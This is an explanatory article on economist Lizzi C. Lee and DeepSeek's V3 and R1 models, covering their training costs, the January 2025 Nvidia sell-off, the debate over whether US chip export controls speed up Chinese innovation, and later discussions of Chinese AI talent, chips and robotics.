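# Lizzi C. Lee on DeepSeek and what it shows about Chinese AI

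## Lizzi Lee, DeepSeek's models and the January 2025 sell-off

Lizzi C. Lee is an economist, not a machine-learning researcher, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute (ASPI), a New York think tank unrelated to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which has the same initials. She has a doctorate in economics from MIT and a bachelor's degree in economics and mathematics from Wellesley College, according to her biography at the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025). After MIT she became a journalist, first at Wall St TV, an independent Chinese media outlet in New York, and then as host of *The Signal Live with Lizzi Lee*, an interview show on Chinese business and technology backed by The China Project. By March 2023 she was also an honorary junior fellow at ASPI's Center for China Analysis, according to ChinaFile. She is now a full fellow there and leads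 its work on economics and technology, according to DigiChina.

Lee joined the debate over Chinese AI in early 2025, after DeepSeek released language models in December 2024 and January 2025 that seemed to match the best American ones at a small fraction of the cost. She wrote an op-ed about what this meant for US sanctions, and then moderated a series of public discussions. How accurate her interpretation is depends largely on what DeepSeek had built and how much it had actually spent.

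### DeepSeek and its two models

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University and co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to decide its trades. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself because outside investors saw no business model in it. Fortune (2025) reported that the early chip purchase let DeepSeek keep training models while other Chinese start-ups scrambled for processors.

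DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a general language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. By DeepSeek's own measurements, it scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 87.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was far ahead of both on competition mathematics and behind both on a test of obscure facts. GPT-4o was seven months old by then, which Patel and colleagues regard as a long time in this field.

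DeepSeek-R1 followed on January 20, 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. DeepSeek made it by further training of V3's base version, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method. For each question, typically in mathematics or programming, the model produced 16 attempts. A program checked each final answer and gave it a reward. The training algorithm then compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

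advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more probable. The older standard method needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is going. Comparing attempts within a group makes that network unnecessary.

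A first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, without human-written reasoning to copy. It also mixed English and Chinese within the same argument. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training.

R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. It scored 79.8% on AIME against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% against 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. It did much worse on recall of obscure facts, scoring 30.1% against 47.0%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, counted 11 benchmarks on which DeepSeek reported scores for both models, with o1 ahead on six. Its analyst suspected that o1 was still slightly better overall, because laboratories tend to publish scores that make their models look good. Patel and colleagues also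 point out that a month earlier Google had released a reasoning model that cost less to use than R1 but received almost none of the attention.

### How the design saves compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). This design is called a mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the "experts", plus one that handles every token. For each token, a routing function scores the 256 and selects the eight with the highest scores to process it. A conventional network of the same size would need about eighteen times as much arithmetic per token. That ratio somewhat overstates the saving, because a conventional network could perform as well with fewer parameters.

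The router has to spread work across the experts, because if it favours a few, the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek's engineers gave each expert an adjustable handicap, which rises when the expert receives too many tokens and falls when it receives too few. Traffic between chips was a harder problem. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must constantly travel between them, and DeepSeek trained on the H800, an Nvidia chip with slower chip-to-chip links than the standard H100. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with the 2022 US export rules, and the US government barred its export to China in October 2023. Epoch AI estimated that, without countermeasures, this traffic alone could have taken longer than the whole training run. DeepSeek scheduled the transfers to overlap with calculation and kept experts that often work together on nearby chips. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that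 the chips ran at only about 23% of their theoretical speed.

Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's other large saving, reduces memory use. A language model refers back to earlier text as it writes, so it stores a set of numbers for each token to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation, these numbers fill much of a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs from that. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in storage at about 93% compared with standard attention. The method requires some extra arithmetic, which becomes noticeable in long texts. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek credits the mixture of experts with making training cheap and the compressed memory with making the finished model cheap to run. The memory saving therefore mostly lowers the cost of answering users and hardly affects the famous training figure.

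### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek calculated that figure in the same report by multiplying the number of GPU-hours the training run used by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. DeepSeek later applied the same method to R1 in the R1 paper.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
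| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s for V3. Dividing 2,788,000 hours by 2,048 chips gives about 1,361 hours, or 57 days.

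In the same paragraph of the report, DeepSeek states that the sum excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is a test run in which engineers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. A new design takes many of these runs, including ones that fail. Patel and colleagues say that multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months. The sum also omits salaries and the full price of the chips, though the $2 rent represents a share of that price for the hours the run used.

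Within those limits the number is believable. Epoch AI checked it from the outside. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴, operations. Even at the modest speed mentioned above, 2,048 H800s could complete that in 55 days. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting and thought that, if anything needed explaining, it was why the run had cost so much.

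DeepSeek's total spending is much larger and much less certain. Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s and many H20s, a weaker model made for China. They valued the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. These are an outside firm's estimates, and DeepSeek has not published accounts to check them against. The two companies also use the chips for trading and serving customers as well as for research. V3's training cluster ran for two months on 2,048 chips, which would be about 4% of the estimated total. The estimated server cost is nearly 300 times the V3 figure, but for these reasons the difference is not evidence that DeepSeek lied about V3.

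Many comparisons that January set the cost of DeepSeek's training run against American companies' total investment. Mok called this neither fair nor direct in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an essay for Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator. It is better to compare the cost of one training run with another. Patel and colleagues say that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which would make DeepSeek's run several times cheaper. Part of that gap is ordinary progress, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, by estimates they cite. DeepSeek's achievement looks real but much smaller than the headlines suggested.

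R1's own cost stayed unknown for months. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was withholding it deliberately, and suggested that the true figure would reveal more chips than the company wished to admit. Epoch AI guessed about $1 million. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), whose supplement put the cost at $294,000. Guo and colleagues report using 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which agrees with the table. The total again excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model, run on A100s. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* soon repeated the old mistake by saying in its subheading that the firm had made the model for $300,000, although the article itself added the $6 million or so for the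 base model. With the base model's training included, the cost comes to roughly $5.9 million.

At launch DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this 27-fold difference to OpenAI's profit margin and thought DeepSeek was selling at little above its running costs. Patel and colleagues believed it was selling at cost to win customers. DeepSeek had set low prices before, and its earlier model DeepSeek-V2 had started a price war among Chinese AI companies in mid-2024. A price depends on the cost of running the model and the profit the seller wants, so it is very weak evidence of what training cost. A company that charges only enough to cover its running costs will never recover what it spent on training.

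### January 27, 2025

On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 16.97%, by FX Empire's figures, and the company lost $589 billion in market value. That was the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, more than double the previous record of about $279 billion, which Nvidia had set the previous September, as Bloomberg reported in The Edge Singapore. Mok's essay and the Asia Society (2025) page for a webinar that Lee moderated two days later are among the accounts that give the fall as 18%, but the correct rounded figure is 17%. The Nasdaq index dropped 3.1% and the S&P 500 1.5%. The Dow Jones, which is less weighted towards technology, rose 0.7%, according to Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025). Shares also fell elsewhere in the AI supply chain. Broadcom, another chipmaker, lost 17% and Oracle 14%, and utilities that had hoped to power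 data centres fell too.

American technology companies were spending billions on Nvidia's processors because they believed that the best AI required enormous numbers of them. If a Chinese firm could get similar results from two thousand second-rate chips, investors reasoned, much of that spending might be unnecessary. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek had shown "it is possible to develop powerful AI models that cost less". The timing of the sell-off was odd, because DeepSeek had published its cost figure a month earlier and R1 had been out for a week. But public attention grew over that weekend, as DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

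Analysts at the investment bank Cantor replied the same day that fears of a peak in chip spending were wrong and that progress would leave the industry "wanting more compute, not less". Their case is a version of the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. But if each task needs half as much compute, total demand for chips grows only if people run more than twice as many tasks. Patel and colleagues thought the paradox was overhyped but closer to the truth than the panic, and pointed out that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 were already rising. After earlier gains in efficiency, AI laboratories had trained bigger models and spent more. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in testimony to Congress, also rejected the idea that high-performance AI could do without huge numbers of advanced chips.

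Even if demand for chips rose in the long run, not every investment would be a good one. A commentator for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) accepted that lower costs could increase use, but worried that companies were overbuilding and would have to find the revenue to justify it. Investors have often lost a great deal of money on new technologies that eventually succeeded.

Nvidia regained about 9% on January 28 and lost 4.1% the next day, ending January 29 about 13% below its price before the crash. The stock later recovered strongly. On September 22, 2025, all three major US indexes closed at record highs for the third straight day, and AP News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 9/22/2025* (2025) listed Nvidia, which had just announced a partnership with OpenAI, among the biggest contributors to the market's rise. The fear that cheap models would soon end the demand for chips had not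 come true, though overbuilding would take longer to become apparent, and a share price cannot settle whether it is happening.

Lee does not appear to have commented publicly on the $5.576 million figure or the sell-off. Her op-ed, *DeepSeek and the Strategic Limits of U.S. Sanctions*, is about export controls.

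## Lee's argument that export controls can speed up Chinese innovation

Shortly before the op-ed, Lee told Kaiser Kuo, a former colleague at The China Project, how she thought China reacts to American pressure. They were discussing the Chinese economy and Beijing's preparations for Donald Trump on Kuo's Sinica Podcast. Kuo released the episode less than a week before Trump's second inauguration, which was also the day DeepSeek released R1. V3 had been out for some weeks, but neither of them mentioned DeepSeek, so her remarks cannot be a reaction to its sudden fame.

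### Pressure, speed and direction

Lee told Kuo that much of what seemed urgent in Trump's first term, such as how many soybeans China would buy, had turned out to be noise. She thought the turning point was the US ban on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and perhaps the earlier sanctions on its competitor ZTE. In her account, Beijing saw that the United States would go to extreme lengths to shut down a Chinese company, and this "sparked a huge push in China for tech self-reliance". Huawei's history fits her account. In 2019 the first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology, including chips, and it appeared to face irreversible decline. Instead it began replacing its American suppliers and made rapid progress, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies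 in Washington.

Lee said that many Chinese officials, strategists and entrepreneurs were very cautious about China's chances of catching up in chips and AI, which she had not expected before talking to them. She illustrated this with a story from Mei Yonghong, a former official at the science ministry. In the 2000s, the ministry's officials rejected a proposal to include new-energy vehicles in a national technology programme, because they thought China could do little more than assemble cars from kits. For a decade they seemed to be right, as state-owned carmakers received government support and achieved little. China has since made great progress in electric vehicles. Lee told the story to explain the officials' humility, but it also suggests that their pessimism about AI is a poor guide to what will happen, though it does not show that government support is enough.

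Lee also said that America had a deep and productive innovation system, which China "still struggles to replicate, let alone surpass". She thought serious Chinese strategists understood this.

Lee was "very skeptical" of *daobi gaige*, the idea that outside pressure can force China to reform. She found it far-fetched that foreigners could make the country change direction or strengthen reformers within the Communist Party. But she thought pressure could make China "get its act together more quickly". Her example was the capital market, not technology. Beijing had talked about reforming it for more than a decade, and she had never seen such urgency.

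This is consistent with her view of the Huawei ban as a turning point if Beijing already wanted to lead in technology and the ban made it hurry. China's official AI strategy of 2017, two years before the ban, aimed to reach a world-leading level in some AI technologies by 2025. Gregory Allen quotes it in CSIS's March 2025 report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Lee said that Beijing saw rivalry as the unavoidable result of China's growth, from an economy 6% the size of America's in the early 1980s to about 75% by 2021, and had prepared for it whichever party held the White House. Export controls can't have caused whatever progress China would have made without them.

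### The op-ed of January 26, 2025

Lee's op-ed appeared in The Wire China the day before Nvidia's crash. She began by writing that DeepSeek's models had "reignited a critical debate" over whether export controls could curb China's technological ambitions. She explained that the official purpose of the controls was to protect US national security and technological supremacy by denying Beijing the hardware behind advances in AI. The free text ends with the next sentence, which begins with "However" and turns to R1. The rest is available only to subscribers.

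The clearest public statement of Lee's thesis is the line under her article's headline: DeepSeek's advances show how the controls "risk accelerating Chinese innovation". Editors often write such lines, so the wording may not be hers. "Risk" is also weaker than a claim that the controls had already backfired.

The line could mean that the controls pushed Chinese engineers to solve certain problems they would otherwise have neglected. It could also mean, much more boldly, that Chinese AI as a whole is advancing faster than it would have with free access to American chips. Lee's publicly available statements do not make clear which she meant. Her remark to Kuo about acting more quickly is about effort, and a country that tries harder with fewer chips may still make less progress.

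### The steps of the argument

Other writers set out in more detail how a shortage of chips could help China. The argument has four steps:

1. Scarce chips make efficiency worth more.
2. Engineers therefore look for savings and find them.
3. The savings last, so China still benefits from them once it has better chips.
4. Chinese chipmakers gain customers that Nvidia can no longer serve, and use the revenue to improve.

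Lee's remark about Huawei and self-reliance comes close to the point about Chinese chipmakers. The other steps in the argument are not documented as hers, but they appear together in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a Brookings commentary published three days after her op-ed. It argues that American engineers with plentiful computing power have less pressure to use it efficiently, whereas Chinese engineers know they cannot simply add more chips. According to the commentary, China will inevitably learn to make leading chips and will then have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

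Several others also argued that export controls can speed up Chinese innovation. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, wrote that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang argued in Newsweek that chip embargoes push Chinese scientists "toward creative solutions".

### Whether scarcity produced the efficiency

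The economic reasoning is sound. Halving the compute for a training run saves any company money, but if the company cannot get more chips at any price, it also lets the company train a model that was previously out of reach. But American companies were short of chips too, so they also had a reason to economise, although the shortage was worse for Chinese companies. Allen's CSIS report cites Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, who described how he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to sell them more.

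V3's design is some direct evidence that the export controls mattered, because DeepSeek worked to improve data transfer between chips, which was the H800's weakness. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, whose analysis CSET also summarised, concluded that limited computing power "likely catalysed some of these innovations".

"Some" seems right. Multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's most important inventions, saves memory, whereas the October 2022 rules covered processing power and the speed of links between chips. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that a young researcher thought of designing an alternative while studying how attention methods were evolving. He said that DeepSeek wanted stronger models from limited resources, but he did not describe this invention as a response to sanctions.

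On February 5, The Wire China published RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a defence of the controls by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim. They answered unnamed "critics" who thought the controls had backfired, and did not mention Lee. They argued that efficiency gains are normal in AI. By their figures, the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months for 12 years, which is 18 halvings, or a reduction of about 262,000 times. American companies also work to get more from a fixed amount of compute. Allen adds that High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing even before the controls, because profits in fast trading can depend on fractions of a second.

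The argument therefore requires Chinese laboratories to have improved faster than they would have without export controls, not just that DeepSeek became more efficient. Liang's interview gives little support for that. In July 2024, 21 months after the first controls, he estimated that the best Chinese work needed about twice as much compute as the best work abroad because of weaker model structure and training methods. Less efficient use of data might double that again, to four times as much. Allen cites a similar estimate from Liang as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s, but in ChinaTalk's translation Liang does not attribute the gap to chips. Scarcity may have encouraged Chinese laboratories to catch up, but by Liang's account they were still behind.

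Lin and Heim also argued that scarce compute limits experiments. They compared training a model to chemistry, in which researchers try many mixtures and discard most of them. If having less compute produced better innovation, they wrote, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. This answers a stronger claim than the Brookings commentator's, which was only that shortages direct effort towards efficiency. Their point about experiments is still a good one, and DeepSeek is an example of it. According to Allen, only four other Chinese companies had as many advanced chips as High-Flyer in mid-2022. DeepSeek had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, but it was among the best-equipped laboratories in China.

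### How tight the early rules were

DeepSeek is also a weak test of whether scarcity speeds up innovation, because its chips were not much worse than the ones it could not legally buy. According to Allen's CSIS report, US officials expected the October 2022 rules to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017, because they thought Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed within the limits.

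However, Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that it can blow to disable faulty parts. It used these fuses to slow the links on A100s without reducing their processing power, and sold them as A800s. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Former officials told Allen that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the government did not ban the two chips until October 2023. During those 12 months Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although that included some products not widely used for AI.

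Lin and Heim at RAND argued that, if the government had corrected its mistake sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) likewise attributes DeepSeek's access to advanced chips to gaps and delays in the rules.

The export controls had only begun to take effect, so it is hard to use DeepSeek as proof that they cannot work. It is also hard to credit them with DeepSeek's success, since a mild restriction probably explains only a modest part of what its engineers achieved.

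### Whether the savings last

An efficient method gives China an advantage over the United States only until American laboratories adopt it. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and Allen reports that American companies were already adopting them by March 2025. Suppose one laboratory has 50,000 chips and another has 500,000, and a new method halves the compute needed for every task. Both can do twice as much, and the larger laboratory still has ten times the capacity. The smaller laboratory can now build something that was previously too expensive, a benefit that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls the "access effect". The larger laboratory can use the same method to build a better model.

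For the Brookings commentator's prediction to come true, China would have to catch up in chips while its engineers still knew something that others did not. No single published method is likely to stay exclusive that long, but an advantage in skill may last longer. Liang told his interviewer that secrecy offers only temporary protection and that DeepSeek's real advantage was its team, which accumulates know-how as it works. If Chinese engineers learned from shortages how to get more out of their hardware, American companies could not acquire all of that skill by reading papers. But it is hard to say how much of it came from the controls, since High-Flyer had needed similar skills for trading.

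### Customers for Chinese chipmakers

The argument about chipmakers does not depend on DeepSeek's efficiency. A chip company needs sales to pay for its next design and programmers to write software for its products. In the 2024 interview, Liang said that many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked a supporting technical community. When Washington blocks Nvidia's sales, Chinese companies have more reason to buy local chips and help build that community. *Back to the Future*, a note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, says the controls have "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) made the same objection when the US government extended the restrictions to the H20, and warned that Nvidia would lose revenue it needed for research.

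Allen's CSIS report disputes the cost to American companies. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so chips it did not sell in China went to other customers, usually American ones. This argument is weaker for products made specially for China, such as the H20. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restrictions on that chip, according to ITIF.

Beijing might have supported its chipmakers just as much without the controls. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, a commentary from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that China expects the United States to cut off its chips at any time and will subsidise domestic production whether or not sales continue. Lee similarly told Kuo that Beijing was preparing for a long rivalry. But this argument mainly concerns the government. Private companies tend to buy the best chips available, as DeepSeek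 did when it trained V3 on Nvidia's, so a ban can change what they buy even if it does not change official policy.

New customers do little for a company that cannot make good chips. Lin and Heim at RAND noted that Huawei's Ascend 910B, from 2022, was only 1.2 times as powerful as its predecessor, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. Huawei had also depended on foreign manufacturing. Reports in October 2024 revealed that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had produced at least hundreds of thousands of AI chip dies for Huawei in violation of the controls.

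Separate restrictions on manufacturing equipment make it harder for China to replace TSMC. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and its chief executive expected the ban on selling them to leave China 10 to 15 years behind. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more hopeful and told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his concerns. He aimed for China to be more than 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor industry by 2028. Allen, who reports both views, thought the United States should take Ren's prediction seriously.

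DeepSeek later became a Huawei customer. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* examines leaked minutes of Liang's 2026 meeting with investors. According to the minutes, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek was buying them mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. DeepSeek needed them less than its larger competitors did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". This is some evidence that Chinese chipmakers gained a customer, but not that their products had become the best choice.

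### China with and without the controls

The controls could have made Chinese engineers more efficient and still have left China worse off. A rough calculation makes the difference clear:

effective compute = number of chips × performance of each chip × efficiency of the methods

Export controls reduce the number or performance of the chips China can get, but may make its methods more efficient. China gains overall only if the extra efficiency outweighs the loss of hardware. A laboratory that had to replace its H100s with the same number of H20s would need methods 6.7 times more efficient just to break even in training. At the usual rate, with the compute needed halving every eight months, that is about 22 months of progress, on top of the ordinary improvement that every laboratory gets. The H800 required a far smaller gain, so DeepSeek's success with that chip does not show that China could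 overcome tighter controls in the same way.

Liang did not think the controls had helped his company. Asked in a July 2024 interview whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Supporters of the controls often cite this answer. CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), for example, describes chips as DeepSeek's biggest constraint by its founder's own admission. That slightly overstates his answer, which compared chips with money. In the same interview he said that what China lacked for innovation was confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people. He also had an obvious interest in being able to buy more chips. Still, the remark is strong evidence against the idea that DeepSeek was better off with the controls.

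Chips also limited DeepSeek after R1's release, when heavy demand for its app caused outages and led the company to stop accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely. A company can train a good model on a few thousand chips and still be unable to serve it to everyone who wants it.

Allen concluded that DeepSeek's innovations were real and that the early controls were badly flawed, but that controls could still slow China down. He thought it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead in AI without them, because before the controls it was producing more AI patents than the United States and spending nearly as much on data centres. This is speculative, because large investments do not always produce the best models. But Allen was right to ask how far China would have got with more chips, and DeepSeek's success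 alone cannot answer that.

He also expected the controls to matter more as companies trained larger models and served more users. Even then, he thought they could at best slow China, and only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei from offering a real alternative to Nvidia.

The disagreement has continued. In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to develop AI. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) accepts that controls can delay China but not that they can secure lasting American leadership. Both could be right, because a country can try harder to catch up and still take longer to do it.

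## Talent, chips and hype in the discussions Lee led, 2025 to 2026

After her op-ed, Lee took part in the debate over Chinese AI mainly as a moderator. She led at least four public discussions between January 2025 and March 2026, three for ASPI and one for the National Committee on US-China Relations. The organisers' published summaries attribute no opinions to her, and a moderator's questions are not reliable evidence of her views. But the topics show what people who follow China wanted to know at each stage, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to answer some of their questions.

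### January and February 2025

The first discussion, on January 29, 2025, opened a series called "China's DeepSeek Moment". Lee's guests were Paul Triolo, an ASPI fellow on Chinese technology; Qiheng Chen, a researcher affiliated with ASPI's China center; and Jenny Xiao, a partner at Leonis Capital. According to Asia Society (2025), they discussed what R1 meant for the technology industry and for US-China rivalry.

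On February 4 Lee spoke to Kevin Xu and Jimmy Goodrich at the National Committee. Xu runs a hedge fund that invests in AI infrastructure and was once an executive at GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Goodrich advises RAND on technology and used to be a vice president of the American chip industry's trade association. In its announcement, the committee repeated the claim that DeepSeek had matched its American competitors with "a fraction of their computing power". Like the cost figure, this was a fair description of one training run but misleading about the company as a whole.

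Specialists already knew of DeepSeek, though many people believed it had come out of nowhere. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (2025), an interview with Goodrich from the following week, introduced it as "a little-known Chinese company". Investors may not have known it, but Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, met the university's AI researchers soon after the crash and learned that they had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years.

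### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Much of the excitement was about the people who built the models. Mok, whose essay cites Liang's July 2024 interview, writes that DeepSeek hired recent graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities and largely let them choose what to work on. If so, China could build leading models without first sending its best students to America.

Zegart and her research assistant, Emerson Johnston, checked the story against DeepSeek's five papers, which listed 223 contributors. Johnston built AI tools to search the internet for where each person had lived, studied and worked, and found good data on 201 of them. Zegart described the results in a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast recorded in July. About 98% had significant training in China, and more than half had never trained anywhere else. Only 49, nearly a quarter, had spent time in the United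 States, most for just one year.

These shares are inexact because 22 authors are missing. If all of them had been to the United States, the proportion with American experience would rise from 24% to 32%, and if none had, it would fall to 22%. The share who trained only in China could be as low as 45% of all the authors. Zegart also said in the podcast that DeepSeek's researchers "were not people who were trained in the United States", which overlooks the 49 with American experience. None of these corrections would change the main result, that most of DeepSeek's contributors learned their trade largely in China.

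The researchers with American experience had been at 65 institutions in 26 states, and some had been in medicine or bioengineering. Zegart had expected them to cluster at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, and did not know whether the pattern was deliberate. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, suggested that it might simply be because not all of them could get into the top departments.

Zegart and Johnston also compared the citation counts of DeepSeek's authors with those of the researchers credited on one OpenAI paper. Zegart said that DeepSeek's median was higher relative to its average, and concluded that the company relied less on superstars and had a better "average bench". Only the first conclusion follows. If the members of one team have 100 citations each and those of another have 200, 300 and 4,000, the first team's median equals its average and the second's is only a fifth of its average, yet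 everyone on the second team has more citations. The comparison does suggest that experience was spread fairly evenly at DeepSeek. This is compatible with Mok's description, since a recent doctoral graduate can have written influential papers.

Zegart inferred that China has a "robust domestic talent pipeline", but the study covered only DeepSeek, which researchers chose because it had succeeded. Without data on Alibaba, Moonshot or the many Chinese laboratories that failed, the study cannot show how much talent China has or whether DeepSeek took an unusual share of it. Where people studied also does not show where their ideas came from, because researchers in China read American papers. The study does establish that a team trained mostly in China can build models close to the best American ones. That matters for US policy because export controls can restrict chips but not the education of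 Chinese engineers in China.

### Chip start-ups and robots, August 2025

By August 22, 2025, the series had moved on from DeepSeek to Chinese technology in general. Lee's guests were Triolo, Rui Ma of AlphaWatch.AI, and Selina Xu, who works on China and AI for Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They discussed what remained difficult in chips, robotics and brain-computer interfaces, and where the next "DeepSeek-style" breakthrough might come from. Asia Society's *China's Tech Front* (2025) advertised the episode with the phrase "Chip Startups Rivaling NVIDIA".

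Later figures make that phrase look premature, at least for Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. In testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026, David Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thought the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Feith cited estimates that it would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the US total of 6.89 million.

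Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, it showed a system that links 8,192 chips to work like a single computer. By Feith's ratio, this would equal roughly 1,000 to 1,600 of Nvidia's best chips, before any loss from moving data between Huawei's chips. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, another ASPI fellow, considered the system an expensive but workable way to train models, but much less useful for lowering the cost of each answer, which is what a company with many users needs.

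Robotics was also less advanced than the demonstrations suggested. More than 200 robotics firms exhibited in Shanghai in 2026, and participants expected many to merge or fail within two years. Unitree, whose humanoid robots had appeared on China's televised Spring Festival Gala, made only about 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025, and people still did roughly 80% of the assembly by hand. Graylin thought that China had a real advantage in hardware and suppliers, which Washington underestimated, but that software was the main obstacle. He therefore advised measuring progress by what the robots can do rather than by how many are built.

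### The one-year review and DeepSeek-V4

On March 2, 2026, Lee moderated a discussion with Graylin and Triolo reviewing the year since R1. Asia Society (2026) asked whether the gap between the two countries was narrowing, shifting or "fundamentally misunderstood". By then, DeepSeek was one of several companies under discussion, along with Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax and Zhipu.

DeepSeek released V4, the successor to V3, in April. In its technical report, DeepSeek was more modest about the model than much of the commentary was. According to Fortune (2026), it wrote that V4 fell "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and that its development trailed the best models by about three to six months. The larger version, V4-Pro, cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, against $30 for OpenAI's model and $25 for Anthropic's. That made it about nine times cheaper than OpenAI's model, whereas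 R1 had been 27 times cheaper than o1 in January 2025. The gap narrowed because DeepSeek charged more for V4-Pro than it had for R1, while OpenAI charged half what it had for o1.

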